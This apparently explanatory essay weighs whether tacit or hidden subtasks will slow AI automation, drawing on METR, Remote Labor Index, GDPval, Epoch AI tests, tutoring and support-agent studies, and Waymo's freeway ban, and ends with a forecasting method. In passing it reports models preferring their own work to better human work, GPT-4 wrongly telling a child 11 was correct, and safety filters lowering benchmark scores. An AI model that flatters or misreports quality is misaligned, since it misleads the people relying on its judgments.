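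A long time horizon does not show that AI could replace an experienced maintainer for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so that they are fair to both people and AI. The human times are closest to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced developer might do the same work much faster. The measure therefore shows how quickly AI is improving at tasks whose instructions include everything important, and is less informative about tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge.

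### Inside an AI company

OpenAI has published data on less tidy work. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published measurements of where agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

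A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, far below 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam uses a stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For September, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would be about 12 minutes.

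The gap is large, but part of it comes from how the comparison was made. When Naam matched the extrapolation to the models OpenAI had measured, the ratio fell to 33. Some tasks that employees give to agents may be impossible or badly described, and benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. A task can also need a person's help for many reasons, from a missing password to a mistake in the code. The data are good evidence that real work is harder for AI than benchmarks are, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from unwritten knowledge.

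METR's November tests included some work without checkable answers, such as designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models had still improved, from clearly below METR's standard a year earlier to about the borderline. Designing a good test requires judgment about what is worth measuring, which is hard to practise without quick feedback on whether the choice was right.

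### What an agent can look up and what it has to ask

AI agents can now meet many of the requirements that earlier models failed to meet. They can read a project's guidelines, copy the style of nearby code, run the tests, and search years of changes and discussions to find out why someone added a line. They sometimes have an advantage over people. Even in the first trial, a developer reported that Cursor had found a useful testing function in the project that the developer hadn't known about.

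How much an agent can learn from written records depends on how developers communicate. Open-source contributors often live far apart and discuss their decisions in writing, so much of their reasoning is available. In a company, two developers might settle the same question over lunch. An agent could then read every file in the repository and still not know why an odd date format has to stay. Recording such decisions would help, and so would an agent that asks before deleting code it can't explain.

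Other questions have no answer yet because nobody has decided. An agent may be able to add a feature in an hour, but the maintainers will have to support it for years, so they have to consider whether enough people need it and whether it fits their plans for the project. As with the client's choice in a legal dispute, an agent can set out the options but can't look up which one the maintainers prefer.

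OpenAI's September report says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. That division of labour is weak evidence that agents couldn't make these choices, because the company also wants people to stay in control.

The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore mostly evidence about an earlier generation of tools. Interviews with developers would have helped a forecaster predict that AI would struggle in old codebases. But a forecaster who treated all unwritten knowledge as a lasting barrier would soon have been wrong, because much of what the models missed was already in the repository and better agents could use it.

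METR could test how much missing information still matters by repeating its comparison with current agents and letting half of them ask a maintainer questions before they start. If maintainers accepted more of that group's code, missing information would still be part of the problem. If both groups' acceptance rates were the same, the remaining failures would more likely come from a lack of ability.

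## Engineering design, plant operation and whole projects

An AI agent can often find out why a programmer wrote an odd line of code by searching the repository. Engineers who run a refinery or redesign a building have no record that complete, because much of what they need to know comes from the equipment, the site or the client. Hidden subtasks should therefore matter more in their work than in programming. But benchmarks cover engineering outside software poorly. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, finds reasonable coverage of at least one task in only 19 of 56 architecture and engineering occupations, compared with 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics.

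### Written procedures in process plants

Workers in refineries and chemical plants follow written procedures that are far more detailed than any job description. Safety researchers still distinguish "work as imagined", which the procedure describes, from "work as done", which is what people do. According to *Performance Analysis Technique* (2026), researchers have compared the two in various industries but seldom in petrochemicals, and methods for monitoring the difference are not well established.

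One option is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and subgoals. An analyst could make one breakdown from the procedure and another from watching the workers, then compare the two. This would reveal actions missing from the procedure, but not necessarily the cues that prompted them.

Not every difference is a hidden subtask. A worker might skip a step to save time, or the procedure might describe a pump that the plant has since replaced.

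Control room operators monitor the process, respond to alarms and deal with problems before they become emergencies. Amazu, Abbas and colleagues note that automation has reduced operators' manual work but can add to their mental load through more alarms and possible failures in abnormal situations. Automation has left operators with the unusual cases, much as AI would leave radiologists with the unusual scans if it cleared the normal ones.

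Plants can also buy software that calculates how to adjust the process. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to predict how it will respond to different settings, and real-time optimisation finds the most profitable way to run it. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* reports that plants seldom let these programs act without a person. Operators check the recommendations and carry them out themselves to reduce the risk of relying on an algorithm alone. They need to understand how the whole process will respond, because its variables affect one another in complicated ways.

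In an invented example of a hidden step, the software recommends raising the temperature in a column by two degrees. The operator refuses because a technician mentioned at the shift change that the column's thermometer has been reading too low since a repair. This is a missing input, since nobody entered it into the system, and an interview about a recent refusal would probably reveal it.

But a plant might keep an operator in charge even if the software had every input, because a wrong setting could cause an explosion. Researchers would need to know which recommendations operators reject, and why, to find out how much of the checking is due to missing information.

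### Freelance projects for AI agents

In design work, researchers can test AI on complete jobs. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the AI data company Scale AI, gives AI agents real projects that freelancers have already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects from 23 categories of work, including architecture and product design. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

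Each project has a written brief, input files and the work the professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the majority says yes. Lund and colleagues contrast this direct test with exposure scores.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried marking each project against a detailed checklist. This often wasn't enough, particularly in design, because an agent could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. This is good evidence that some requirements for acceptable work were unwritten, though a longer checklist might have captured more of them.

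The best agent in 2025 completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). The table shows the problems evaluators found across all agents. One piece of work could have several problems, and the last column is a rough assessment.

| Problem | Share of AI work affected | Example | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made from basic shapes | Lack of ability, perhaps combined with unwritten standards |
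| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Lack of ability |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file | Lack of ability or unsuitable software |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view | Failure to check the work |

Most of these failures reveal little about hidden expertise, because anyone can tell that an eight-second video is too short. Some agents had sketches in their input files but drew floor plans that did not match them. Some of the work classed as poor quality could have fallen short of subtler professional standards, but that category also includes very crude work.

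The test conditions also limited the agents' performance. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents in the first round had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Some popular design programs, such as Fusion 360, did not run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

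By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this score for Claude Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The leading companies have released stronger models since then, so a new test would probably produce a higher score. Outsiders can inspect only 10 of the 240 projects, and Epoch AI's verdict on the benchmark, given on its *Remote Labor Index* page, is "Not enough info".

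Better conditions explain some of the increase. Agents now have up to 24 hours for each project and can use more than 30 professional programs. But Brand and Burnham note that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 4% even after the organisers extended the time limit and added software. Better models therefore probably account for much of the later improvement.

The organisers also added a second agent as a critic. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the first agent revised the work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. This improved the results even though the critic worked from the same brief, so some of the earlier failures came from poor checking, not from missing information.

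One of the architecture projects shows what the agents could do by July. They had to produce a floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. They were given a scanned official plan, photographs of the site and measurements. Newer models drew more accurate plans, and Fable 5's was the best, but a client would still not have accepted its work. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

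An evaluator would have to open the 3D model to discover this. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which it calibrated to match human evaluators' decisions about earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress, but it could not replace human evaluators.

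In the 2025 round, human evaluators took only 11 minutes on average to decide whether to accept a piece of work that might have taken a professional days. They had the professional's version to compare it with, and much of the AI's work had obvious faults. Approving a structural drawing may take an engineer longer, because there is no finished version for comparison and the one dangerous error may be hard to find.

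### What happens when someone packages a task

Benchmark designers need tasks that every model can attempt under the same conditions, so they collect the necessary information and write instructions that an outsider can follow. For the RLI, the professional who had done the project provided the brief and input files, already knowing how the job had turned out and what information it had required. Reviewers asked for clarifications or missing materials when necessary.

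The table compares the steps in a typical architect's commission with the bathroom project in the benchmark. The steps are illustrative because no published account describes how the original architect worked.

| Step in a typical commission | What the benchmark designers do |
|---|---|
| Find out what the client wants | Put it in the brief |
| Decide what to photograph and measure at the site | Provide the photographs and measurements |
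| Notice that something is missing and ask for it | Complete the files in advance |
| Show the client a draft and revise it | Omit this step, because the agent submits its work once |
| Judge whether the drawings are good enough to deliver | Leave this to the agent |

The agent has only the last step left to do. The designers also excluded categories of work that depend on talking to clients or working in a team. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because they are self-contained, with a clear brief and price. This makes the test fair, but the automation rate measures how often AI succeeds after a person has done many of the hidden subtasks. Even a score of 100% would not show that an agent could find a client, work out what the client needed and complete the job.

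If the RLI's files contain everything the professional needed, missing inputs can't explain most of the failures. The agents must have lacked the ability, the right software or a good enough sense of the required quality. The low scores therefore support the claim about hidden subtasks less than they first appear to.

Benchmark designers can deliberately leave a hidden subtask in a task. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, uses incomplete instructions and disorganised records. In one task, a client named Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her she would qualify for a large tax break on either date, but it didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027.

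Anna hadn't asked about a deadline, but a good tax adviser would have mentioned one. The agent could work out the date from what she had told it, so the subtask was hidden but no input was missing. If the instructions had included "list any deadlines", the task would have tested only tax knowledge.

### Why one test gives 74% and another 4%

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in several industries, including manufacturing and real estate. Experienced practitioners wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment using a price list and international standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a human's. The overall score doesn't show how well AI does at engineering because it averages all the occupations.

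In February 2026, the best model matched or beat the human work in 74% of GDPval comparisons. Brand and Burnham compared this with the top scores on the RLI and on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law.

| Benchmark | Information the agent receives | Average human time | Top score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Only what it needs | 7 hours | 74% |
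| APEX-Agents | Much more than it needs | 2 hours | 30% |
| RLI | Only what it needs | 29 hours | 4% |

Scores were lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though the APEX-Agents tasks were shorter. Packaging may partly explain this, because in APEX-Agents an agent has to find the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects, as an office worker might. But the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of packaging alone.

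The type of work explains the much larger gap between GDPval and the RLI better than packaging does. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while RLI projects mostly involve images, video, audio and 3D models, which AI handles less well. Packaging can't explain the gap because both benchmarks give the agent only the information it needs.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on the RLI stayed level or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for a project. This differs from the software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, where longer tasks are harder for AI. On the RLI, AI still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

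Later scores are not always comparable with the 74%. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and reported in June that Fable 5 led with a rating of 1932. The rating compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 would match a professional.

Another benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including chip and hardware design. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in November 2026 with 206 tasks from specialist companies. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report a top score of 19.3%, from GPT-6.2 Astra. They chose fields where they expected the most advanced models to be valuable, and they designed the test to be difficult. So 74% and 19.3% should not be read as two estimates of how much professional work AI can do.

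### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

An organisation can avoid some of the problems with packaged tasks by testing AI on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this. In February, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. In October, Epoch AI ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools themselves, and Epoch AI held their work to the standards it expects of humans. The leading models scored 65% on average.

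Epoch AI ran another round of tests in November on six models, two of them new. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

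An AI model can score 82% and still complete nothing to the required standard. If a report needs ten things and the model always gets eight of them right, a person has to finish every report. This resembles the indivisible bundle of tasks in Autor and Thompson's model. The AI might still save a lot of time if finding and fixing the two problems takes less time than writing the report.

Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. Contractors usually get instructions for a specific piece of work, while employees are expected to know what the organisation wants without being told in detail. The result may therefore mean that AI can do this analysis once somebody has specified it well. But this was only one task, and the contractor may have done it less well than Epoch AI's staff would have.

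Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, but on GDPx it scored 16.4% and came second to Astra. Kan and colleagues point out that safety filters lowered both models' GDPx scores. A forecaster studying bridge design or plant maintenance therefore can't rely on a general ranking and needs a test of that work.

### Tacit or just unfamiliar

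A low score doesn't show whether the missing skill is tacit. Suppose a client rejects an agent's design for a room because the proportions are awkward. The agent may lack a sense of proportion that architects have but can't explain, or it may have seen too few 3D models in training.

In another RLI project, the agent had to redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were too simple and rounded. The brief didn't state this standard, but it wasn't tacit, because anyone who knew jewellery could have explained it in a sentence.

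Rapid improvement suggests that many of the missing skills were only unfamiliar. The best RLI score rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Mertens and colleagues, who have collected more than 60,000 workers' evaluations, also found broad, continuous improvement on text-based tasks. Agents failed at RLI projects partly because they used computers poorly, and that skill is improving too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for an earlier model that took nearly twice as long.

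But AI can also learn tacit skills where people leave enough examples, so its improvement at a skill does not prove that the skill was never tacit. Architects, for example, have published huge numbers of drawings and pictures from which AI can learn what a good one looks like. If a plant operator rejects a recommended setting and records only the new temperature, a model trained on the plant's data gets an example of the decision without the reason for it.

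## Mathematics tutoring: AI that learns what experts cannot say

AI may be able to learn a skill from a record of decisions, even without the reasons behind them. Researchers tested this in mathematics tutoring by comparing two kinds of guidance on how to answer a student's mistake, one from interviews with expert teachers and one from a language model given experts' replies to students. The language model's guidance led to better replies. This counts against the assumption that AI cannot do work that experts cannot fully describe, and that assumption is one of the main reasons to expect hidden subtasks to stall automation.

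### When programs needed rules from experts

The assumption fitted the AI of the 1980s, when companies built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. A developer interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules, and went back with more questions when the program made a mistake. This worked for some jobs, such as checking that the parts in a customer's computer order would work together. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON for this, and it worked because the company's staff could state the rules for combining parts.

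In other fields, getting rules out of experts took so long that developers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues write that experts struggle to put their reasoning into words, and that somebody then has to analyse and organise what they do say. Polanyi's paradox was a direct obstacle because the program left out any step that no expert had mentioned.

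### What four teachers could explain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, carried out a CTA with four experienced mathematics teachers. They used conversations from a chat service for children in the first to fifth grades, where novice tutors often met a mistake with a stock phrase such as "Good try." Two of the teachers rewrote these replies and met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The other two then tried out the resulting guide, which has three steps:

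1. Infer what kind of mistake the student made, such as a guess or a careless slip.
2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
3. Identify the purpose of that strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student.

In one conversation, a child answered that 15 minus 6 is 11. The novice tutor replied, "That was a good effort." An expert counted down six numbers from 15 to show how to reach 9. GPT-4, without the guide, told the child that 11 was correct.

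The guide made GPT-4 better at this. Other teachers compared each new reply with the novice's original on a scale from −2 to 2, where a positive score meant the new reply was better. Experts' replies averaged 1.02. GPT-4 averaged 0.51 without the guide and 0.84 when it worked through the three steps, so the guide closed about two-thirds of the gap. When the researchers filled in the three steps at random, GPT-4's average fell to 0.26, which suggests that the improvement depended on sensible choices and not just longer instructions.

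### What a model inferred from experts' replies

Wang and colleagues published 700 of these conversations, each with both the novice's reply and an expert's. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of them to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. The model produced a guide of about eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and finish with encouragement.

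For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps to match the CTA guide.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each responded to five mistakes. Most first read one of the guides, but one group had none. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared the scores with those of experts who had responded to the same mistakes.

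| Guide | Model's replies: improvement over no guide | Novices: points behind experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.84 |
| Model's guide, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| CTA guide | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's guide from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's guide from conversations, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

In the first experiment, the guide that the model produced from conversations, with no limit on the number of steps, beat the CTA guide by 0.246 points. In the second, it reduced the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the CTA guide did. Novices who used it scored about the same as experts, although the 95% confidence interval ranged from 0.6 points below experts to 0.8 points above them.

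The CTA guide did no better than the one GPT-4o wrote without any conversations. The model had presumably learned much about teaching from its training data, so months of interviews made little difference to these scores. The conversations, however, added about 0.28 points in the first experiment.

Some of the CTA guide's disadvantage may come from its format. With a limit of three steps, the model's guide no longer clearly beat the CTA guide. It is also a bare list of options, which suits a researcher labelling teachers' decisions better than a beginner learning to tutor.

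### More caring, but not clearly more useful

Higher scores for caring accounted for about 60% of the advantage over the CTA guide in the first experiment and about 80% in the second. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment.

The model's guide makes acknowledging the student's effort a separate step, while the CTA guide lists encouragement as one of eleven possible strategies. About 60% of replies from people who used the model's guide began with a caring phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". These openings closely resemble the stock praise that the expert teachers had set out to improve.

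The CTA seems to have captured much of what makes a guide useful. Cho and colleagues also tested general teaching tips from a college and a university. These scored about as well overall as the model's guide but 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness. The CTA guide scored only 0.17 points lower than the model's guide on usefulness.

A trial with real students also supports the CTA. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 783 tutors an AI assistant that used the CTA guide to suggest replies. Students whose tutors had the assistant passed the short end-of-lesson test 66% of the time, compared with 62% for other students. For students of lower-rated tutors, the rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the assistant asked students to explain their thinking more often and used generic encouragement less, and their students did not rate them as any less caring.

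*Tutor CoPilot* counts generic encouragement as a low-quality strategy, so higher caring scores may not mean that students learn more. But the trial did not test a guide inferred from conversations, and such a guide might have done even better.

The trial is also a reason for caution when using a CTA in a forecast, because describing hidden steps can help developers automate them. The teachers' guide appeared in October 2023, and tutors were using software based on it by the following March.

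### Had the experts really been unable to say it?

The model's guide is written in plain words, and most teachers could probably have told a novice to acknowledge a student's effort. The four teachers in the CTA had at least mentioned encouragement. So although Cho and colleagues present their results as support for Polanyi's paradox, acknowledging effort looks more like a hidden step, or one that the guide failed to emphasise, than like knowledge nobody could express.

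A CTA with four teachers is also a weak test of what experts can say. Only two of them developed the guide, and the surgical studies suggest that further interviews would have found more. So the experiments show that a model can improve on one small CTA, but they don't show that it can learn things no interview could uncover.

The scoring also has limits. When eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies to check it, their ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which probably matters more for learning. Cho and colleagues got similar results when they used a Grok model as the judge and when they repeated the first experiment with two Claude models, so the findings do not depend on GPT-4o's preferences alone.

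GPT-4o rated the replies it wrote using the guide from conversations 0.675 points higher than the experts' replies. In the earlier study, teachers had preferred the experts' replies to GPT-4's. The newer model may be better, or teachers may notice something that an AI judge misses. Nobody showed the replies to students, and each experiment covered only one reply to one mistake. A tutor also has to keep a child's attention for a whole lesson and decide what to teach next.

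The result also depended on how capable the model was. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from March 2024, the CTA guide worked better than any guide the model inferred. A forecaster who ran the experiment with that model would have concluded that interviews were the better source of expertise.

Still, GPT-4o improved in the experiments when given what experts had written, without anyone first explaining what made their replies good. This undermines the simplest argument for a stall, which is that a model cannot learn from teachers who cannot fully explain their skill.

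### Passing on the habits of the best support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports a larger test, in a real workplace. It covers 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. An AI assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agents could ignore it.

The developers trained the assistant on past chats, along with data on whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that much of what those agents do is hard to specify, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer, but no one had to write rules for these skills.

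Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly and had slightly lower customer ratings. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who lacked it. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the most skilled ones.

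Some of this benefit had little to do with tacit skill. The assistant found documents quickly and improved the English of the agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines. But the agents also seem to have learned from it. When the assistant was down, those who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before using it.

The company did not assign most agents to the assistant at random, so the better results could partly reflect which agents got it first. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) supports the main finding with a randomised experiment. It reports that Alibaba's support agents worked faster and got better ratings with an AI assistant, and that the weaker agents gained most.

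The assistant shortened chats by about 10% for the most common problems, which agents already knew how to solve, and by 14% for moderately rare ones. It shortened chats by 11% for the rarest problems, where it made no suggestion if it had too few examples.

The supply of good examples could also shrink. The best agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from.

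### Driving on city streets and through roadworks

Driving was once a standard example of work that relies too heavily on tacit knowledge to program. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that anyone could find the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Levy later co-wrote the forecast based on lawyers' bills.

Nobody wrote out a complete set of such rules, but driverless cars now make these turns every day. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

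Learning from recorded driving is only part of the explanation. Waymo's cars also have detailed maps, laser sensors, and coverage of every direction at once. As with the heart-rate monitor for newborns, a machine may do well by using information that people don't have.

Freeways have been harder. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco. Another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that Waymo also restricted its freeway driving in other states. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports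 that this was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides that year.

The ban is a legal barrier, but it followed a failure of ability. Construction closures are much rarer than ordinary traffic, and each can have a different layout, so a car has fewer similar cases to learn from. Similarly, the customer support assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples.

The failures are weaker evidence that the missing skill is tacit. Any driver could state the rules "stay out of the closed lanes" and "don't overtake a patrol car that is holding back traffic". The difficulty may be recognising when a rule applies, for example when workers have only begun to put out the cones. Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, so simple instructions were evidently not enough.

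### Where records can replace explanation

These cases suggest that tacit skill is a weak barrier to automation where AI developers have many records of what skilled people did and how it turned out, and a stronger one where they don't. The table applies this to work from this section and earlier ones, and its last column is a rough assessment.

| Work | What the records contain | Barrier from tacit skill |
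|---|---|---|
| Answering a mistake in a tutoring chat | The student's messages, with a novice's and an expert's reply | Weak |
| Common customer support problems | Whole chats, and whether the agent solved the problem | Weak |
| Driving in ordinary city traffic | What the car's sensors detected, and what happened next | Weak |
| Driving through construction closures | The same, but for fewer and more varied cases | Stronger |
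| Assessing a sick newborn | Measurements, notes and test results, but little about how the baby looked | Stronger |
| Rejecting a recommended plant setting | The setting the operator chose, but not the reason | Stronger |

The number of records a model needs depends on its earlier training. A few hundred conversations were enough for GPT-4o to write a better tutoring guide, and adding more beyond a certain point made little difference. But its training data already covered arithmetic and common teaching advice. A model trained without that material would need many more examples.

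The records also have to include what the expert was responding to. Text chat suits this kind of learning because the tutor and the model can read the same messages, but only 122 of the 280 conversations that Cho and colleagues set aside for testing included the whole mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues explain that some problems appeared only on a shared whiteboard. Cho and colleagues left out the incomplete conversations, which made the task easier than it would have been with parts of the problem missing. In a classroom, a teacher might also notice a child's frown or a long pause, which a transcript would not show.

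Training data also has to distinguish good work from bad. The support chats included results, and the tutoring conversations had labels showing which reply was the expert's. If an organisation records only what its workers did, a model may learn their mistakes along with their skill.

Employers can start recording work that is not yet recorded, but workers may object. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, mention a backlash at Meta, which collects data on employees' work activity to train AI. In their experiment, 61 professionals completed simulated tasks, such as negotiating a discount with a customer, and then decided whether their organisation could reuse the material. They were less willing to allow reuse by AI systems than by other people. Those who agreed to AI reuse were less likely to release their conversations with coworkers than their finished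 work or written reasoning.

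## Turning a cognitive task analysis into a forecast

For each step in a cognitive task analysis, a forecaster can ask whether the organisation keeps records that AI could learn from. A job description doesn't show this. To turn the answers into a forecast, the forecaster has to give a probability for an outcome that others can check on a set date.

### From interviews to probabilities

There is no standard way to do this, but the cases so far suggest a procedure:

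1. Choose a listed task, a group of workplaces and a date. Keep a copy of the task's wording, because it may change. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates to O\*NET since 2023, which added, dropped and re-rated tasks.
2. Interview several practitioners from more than one workplace, and watch some of them work. One expert is not enough, since even prompted surgeons left out a third of the steps.
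3. List the steps in order, with the cues that practitioners use at each one and the number of practitioners who mentioned it.
4. Answer four questions about each step. Does anyone record the information it depends on? Are there past examples, with results, for an AI system to learn from? How does anyone check the result? Who must answer for a mistake?
5. Give a probability that people will still do the step on the chosen date, and define "still do" precisely enough for a stranger to judge.

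In the invented example below, an insurance company's adjuster assesses a claim for water damage in a home. The forecast is for 31 December 2028. People "still do" a step if employees do it in more than half of such claims at 20 named insurers.

| Step | Is the input on record? | Are there examples to learn from? | How does anyone check it? | Who answers for it? | Chance that people still do it |
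|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with the policy | Yes | Many | Reread both documents | The insurer | 15% |
| Estimate the damage from photographs | Yes | Many, with repair bills | Compare with the final bill | The insurer | 30% |
| Feel for damp beyond the area in the photographs | No | Few | Visit again | The insurer | 80% |
| Ask when the leak began and judge the answer | Partly, in recorded calls | Some, but few show whether the answer was true | Often impossible | The insurer | 50% |
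| Approve or refuse payment | Yes | Many | Wait for an appeal | A named employee | 70% |

These percentages are judgments. A good starting point would be the share of similar steps that people still did two years after AI tools for them became available. The forecaster then adjusts it for the answers in the table. Feeling for damp gets 80% rather than 95% because insurers could post moisture sensors to their customers. Approving payment gets 70% because of the insurers' own rules, which the forecaster would learn from a compliance manager rather than an adjuster. The forecaster also can't learn from interviews how good AI is or what it costs, so they should try current systems on each step and work out whether using them would be worth the money.

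*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) treats the consequences of mistakes more mechanically. Gao and Huang had language models rate 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm a failure could do. Their formula caps the automation score at 0.3 where a failure could lead to serious litigation, and sets it to zero where a failure could injure or kill someone. The zero is too strict for a forecast, since driverless taxis carry passengers every day even though a driving error can kill. Liability should raise a forecaster's probability that people stay involved, but not to certainty.

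Combining the steps into a forecast for the whole task takes some care. If the five steps were independent, the chance that people still do at least one of them would be:

1 − (0.85 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 98%

If the same conditions, such as insurers' general distrust of AI, kept people on every step, the chance that people still do some of the task would be only 80%, the highest figure in the table. Either way, "people will still do some of this task" is a safe prediction for almost any job, so it isn't very useful. Forecasts about particular steps, or about how much of people's time the task still takes, are more informative.

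### Scoring the forecast

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that adjusters will still check for damp by touch, and they do, the score for that step is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they don't, it is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

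Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% and says so has an expected score of 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.20, which is worse, because the one failure in five would score a full point.

A single result proves little, since an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. Scores also depend on how easy the questions are, so two methods can be compared only on the same tasks. For example, if people still do 90% of the steps in a study, a forecaster who answers 90% every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the work.

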